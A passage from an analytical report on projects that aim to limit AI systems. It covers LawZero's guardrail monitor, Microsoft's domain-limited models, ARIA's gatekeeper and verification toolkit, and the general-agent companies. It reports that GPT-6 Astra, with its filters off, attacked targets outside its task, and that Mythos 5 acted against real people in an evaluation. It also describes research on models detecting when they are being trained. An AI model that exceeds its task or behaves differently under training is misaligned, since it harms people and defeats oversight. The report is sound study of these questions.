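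Bengio did not expect this money to pay for a full-sized system. According to TRT World, he told *The Guardian* that the first step was to demonstrate the method, starting from open-source models. LawZero would then try to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading models. He thought a guardrail would need that scale because it has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

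On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million in funding for LawZero, about three months before its original money was due to run out. LawZero (2026) plans to spend it on more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing facilities in Canada. The announcement does not specify each country's share or a timetable. The chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources in July.

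The governments' reasons were only partly about safety. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of "sovereign AI capacity", and its industry minister, Mélanie Joly, of good jobs and domestic capacity. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, praised the design as an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents", but he also wanted technological sovereignty. A government with these motives might be just as willing to fund a home-grown agent. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from market and government pressures. But governments have now promised it several times what it had raised from donors by August 2025.

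#### What LawZero has made

LawZero's main result so far is the mathematical safety case for the Predictor, the component that estimates how likely statements are to be true. It has also run experiments on existing language models. In one, its researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed a particular sentence. They either blanked out some of the activity, as developers often do during training, or added random noise. They then asked the model to identify that sentence in a multiple-choice question. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), could do this easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart.

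The result matters for any limit that developers instil through training, because a model that can recognise the traces of a training method might detect when it is being trained, and might then behave differently in use. The experiment doesn't show that any model does this, and it tested ordinary language models rather than a Scientist AI.

Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported in July that LawZero had roughly 40 staff and hoped to reach 100 within a year. LawZero has not decided what it will eventually sell. Its immediate goal was a guardrail that customers could attach to existing models. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, saw several possible uses for its work: LawZero might help companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, build its method into their own models, or one day offer a complete alternative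 to ChatGPT and Claude. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

#### Guarding other companies' agents

The guardrail would run alongside an agent such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy up its customer records, and the agent proposes to delete a database. The guardrail would estimate the probability that the deletion would cause harm, based on what the agent had done and written so far, and block it if that probability was above a threshold.

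The choice of threshold could decide how much protection customers get. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1 per cent of them, somebody has to deal with ten false alarms a day. The customer could raise the threshold to get more work done, but the guardrail would then block fewer dangerous actions. LawZero's executives expect companies to want the protection anyway. Insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI, which gives businesses a financial reason to accept some interruptions.

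A guardrail like LawZero's first product limits what an agent can do, but it doesn't change what the agent is trying to do. It could make agents safer, but it might also increase the use of general agents, since a bank that would not trust an agent alone might trust one with a guardrail. Sam Ramadori, LawZero's executive director, told Patriquin that he would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody needed to buy from LawZero.

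LawZero is also working on agents. When releasing the safety case in July 2026, LawZero (2026) acknowledged that the argument does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on top of the Predictor, and described such extensions as "precisely the directions of current research". This makes commercial sense, because many customers want an AI that carries out tasks. But Scientist AI differs from other systems because it removes agency, and LawZero has yet to publish a comparable safety case for a version that acts.

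### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a Superintelligence Team that would build "humanist superintelligence", his term for very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he described systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific". They would stay within limits and face "real restrictions on autonomy".

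Suleyman wants to limit AI for a reason similar to that of many alignment researchers. He argued that a superintelligence that kept improving itself would have to be contained and aligned forever, and he had met nobody who could give a reassuring explanation of how people could guarantee its safety. He thought a series of systems for particular fields would be easier to control. He also admitted that developers of less safe systems might progress faster, so companies and governments would have to coordinate.

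The statement commits Microsoft to very little that an outsider could check. A firm domain limit might bar a medical system from writing software. A firm limit on autonomy might require a person's approval after an hour of work or before any purchase. Suleyman set no such limits, and "tend towards" allows exceptions. He also proposed no cap on power. "Problem-oriented" comes closest to a bounded goal, but a problem such as providing cheap clean energy has no obvious end.

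Suleyman's own examples vary in how limited they are. The medical one, MAI-DxO, fits a limited design best, because a hospital could use such a system for diagnosis and nothing else. MAI-DxO is an orchestrator (software that coordinates AI models). It diagnosed 85 per cent of a set of difficult published cases, whereas human doctors managed about 20 per cent at most. Another example is an AI companion for everybody, which would help people learn, act and be productive. It would need to know something about nearly everything its users do, so it is hard to see what its domain would exclude.

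Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing its own AGI research and capped the computing power it could use to train a model (Fortune, 2025). Suleyman complained that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. The two companies renegotiated the deal shortly before he announced the new team, so Microsoft began talking about AI "within limits" just after it was freed from the cap on its own models. Suleyman said he rejected the idea of a race to AGI, but Axios, in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), interpreted the launch as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in one.

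#### What Microsoft has released

In June 2026, Microsoft released seven models of its own at its Build conference, where Suleyman repeated his commitment to humanist superintelligence. Several are specialised, including one that transcribes speech and one that makes and edits images. Like Drexler's services, these do jobs that end when they deliver a result.

The main release, MAI-Thinking-1, is a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them used at a time. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Seven In-House AI Models At Build 2026* (2026) reports Microsoft's claim that the model matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a software engineering benchmark and scored 97 per cent on a mathematics competition. Raters also compared its conversation with another Claude model's across a wide range of tasks. MAI-Thinking-1 supports "function calling", which lets developers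 connect it to other software. These are features of a general model that can become part of an agent. Another of the seven, a small coding model, was already designed for agents.

Microsoft also made its Discovery platform generally available. TechRadar's *‘We need an AI that places humanity first’* (2026) describes specialised agents that generate and test scientific hypotheses in a continuous loop. People deploy these agents for a particular purpose, but the loop need not end by itself. Users would have to limit it through the question they ask or by deciding to stop.

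By August, Ali Farhadi was leading the Superintelligence Team. He told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that Microsoft planned to build its own frontier models and tune them for specific industries, with self-sufficiency as the long-term mission. Tuning a model for an industry makes it more useful there but doesn't necessarily remove its other abilities. A general model with extra training in law can still write software, so a customer would get a model that performs better in one domain but isn't limited to it.

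The next set of models, in November 2026, went further towards autonomous work. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) gives the team's mission as building "the very best models in the world". It promises prices low enough for customers to "run agents 24-7 doing real engineering work". Running agents around the clock is difficult to combine with tight restrictions on autonomy, because an agent that works through the night cannot wait for a person to approve each important step. But such work doesn't require an open-ended goal, since an agent could spend the whole night on one repair and then stop.

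One of these models, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, shows that a narrow domain can do little to guarantee that a system's effects will be limited. Microsoft describes its cybersecurity models as tools for defence, and claims that this one beats GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2 per cent of the cost per task. Skill in cybersecurity can give a system access to many other fields, and a low price makes it practical to run many more copies.

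Microsoft has built some models for narrow tasks, but its reasoning and coding models are not limited in the way Suleyman's announcement suggested. It may still add firmer rules. In September 2026, Microsoft AI opened a public consultation, *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), on a code of conduct for its models. A code can state which actions need a person's permission, but Microsoft would still have to train its models to follow it, which other developers have found difficult.

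### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, which funds ambitious research for the British government, published the original plan for Safeguarded AI in early 2024. David Dalrymple, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, directed the programme. The programme's central idea was a "gatekeeper", which ARIA described as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA wanted numerical safety guarantees, like those for nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

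Under ARIA's plan, an energy network operator that wanted help from a powerful AI would receive a system for running the network, instead of consulting a general model and following its advice. The system would come with evidence that it met a mathematical specification. ARIA hoped successful examples would persuade other countries that powerful AI should reach users only through gatekeepers of this kind.

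ARIA originally set aside £18 million, almost a third of the programme's £59 million, for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. Up to five teams spent three and a half months preparing full proposals. In late 2025, ARIA dropped this part of the plan. It later cancelled a second round of funding for applications such as energy networks and clinical trials, though the projects it had already funded could continue. In one of these projects, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients.

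ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, falsifying its hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI (AI with both peaceful and harmful uses) might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people much less if anyone can bypass it and use an equally powerful model directly. In the revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient.

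The £18 million has gone to a toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents write software and prove that it works as specified. The process goes roughly like this:

1. People, with help from AI, write a mathematical description of what a program must do and what it must never do.
2. AI agents write the program and search for a proof that it meets the description.
3. A small, trusted checker tests the proof.
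4. People examine the description and its assumptions.

The agents that write the program need not be limited. They could be general systems whose motives nobody understands, because users would rely on the proof instead of trusting the agents. This is a practical way to use AI without first solving alignment, but it protects people only from faults in the finished program. An agent could still break into another computer while searching for a proof, and the checker couldn't stop it. Ammann acknowledges that the approach's value still depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are, and lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

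ARIA has chosen cybersecurity as the first application. An earlier American military programme showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers on real equipment, including a manned helicopter. Formal verification used to take so much human effort that engineers could apply it only to fairly small systems. ARIA hopes AI can remove this obstacle. Its open-source toolkit should remain available after ARIA's programme ends in 2027.

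Some task-limited AI may still come out of the programme. Ammann describes a possible control system with a main controller, a monitor and a backup. The main controller might be a neural network that balances an electricity grid. If the grid moved towards a dangerous state, the monitor would hand control to the backup. Engineers would certify how the three parts behave together, so they would not need to prove that the network always makes good decisions. That system would have one job and a fixed set of actions. But the programme also aims to allow AI into work that currently needs a person to oversee every step, so success could make AI more autonomous as well as safer.

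### The companies building general agents

LawZero describes the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents. LawZero is a critic of these companies and hopes to supply their guardrails, but its description fits OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher and Anthropic's work on automated alignment research. Google DeepMind's Gemini is among the systems LawZero wants to monitor.

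These companies do impose limits, but most of those limits restrict access to a finished model or what it is allowed to act on. Removing such restrictions is a useful test of whether the model itself is limited. When AISI switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber filters, the model often attacked simulated targets outside its task. A working quantilizer or impact penalty would still affect how a system chose its actions after the filters were switched off.

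Anthropic's restrictions on access to Mythos 5 reduce the number of people who could misuse it, but those with access receive the same highly capable system. Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in AISI's July evaluation, even though AISI, a government safety institute, had no wish to harm anyone.

Withholding a model is an even clearer example of a limit on release. When OpenAI decided not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, it protected customers but did not change the model. Staff could still have run it and been exposed to the same behaviour.

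Training a model to respect its instructions falls between these restrictions and a bounded design. Unlike a filter, it changes the model's own behaviour. But it produces a tendency that has no known bound and that developers can measure only in the situations they test.

Google DeepMind's MONA builds a limit into training. Its small experiments make it an option for future agents, but they don't show that Gemini has a limited design.

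### How support has changed since 2015

In 2015, researchers who wanted to limit an AGI focused heavily on its goal. Yudkowsky was writing about tasks that end, Taylor had just proposed the quantilizer, and MIRI was moving towards a plan built on a task AGI. The approach has since lost its main institutional supporter, MIRI, which now campaigns for a halt. None of the organisations in the table is building an AGI around a goal designed to end. People give agents bounded jobs every day, but usually by instructing a system that has no built-in reason to stop.

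Limits on agency have gained the most support. Karnofsky suggested tool AI in an essay about a charity, and Bengio's version now has a research staff at LawZero and the backing of two governments. The Future of Life Institute has supported this approach without building systems itself. It has funded LawZero, and its leader, Anthony Aguirre, has argued that nobody should combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system.

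Limits on domain have received mixed support. Companies find specialised models useful and cheap to run, and Microsoft has made specialisation part of its public case for safety, but ARIA cancelled the funding round that would have supported more products for particular fields. Limits on power have lost support within companies, as shown by the end of Microsoft's cap on computing power, and now appear mainly in proposals for laws and treaties.

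Funding for limited designs remains small. LawZero's first US$35 million, all C$300 million from Canada and Germany and all £59 million from ARIA come to well under half a billion US dollars. That money is spread over several years, and much of ARIA's share no longer goes towards limiting AI systems. By comparison, AI companies spend billions of dollars on training environments, which are only one part of the cost of building an agent. Investors valued OpenAI alone at US$852 billion in March 2026, though comparing a valuation with these budgets exaggerates the difference in spending.

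This difference is a particular problem for LawZero because Bengio thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. LawZero would have to match the leading companies' results with far less money, raise much more, or persuade one of those companies to train a Scientist AI for it.
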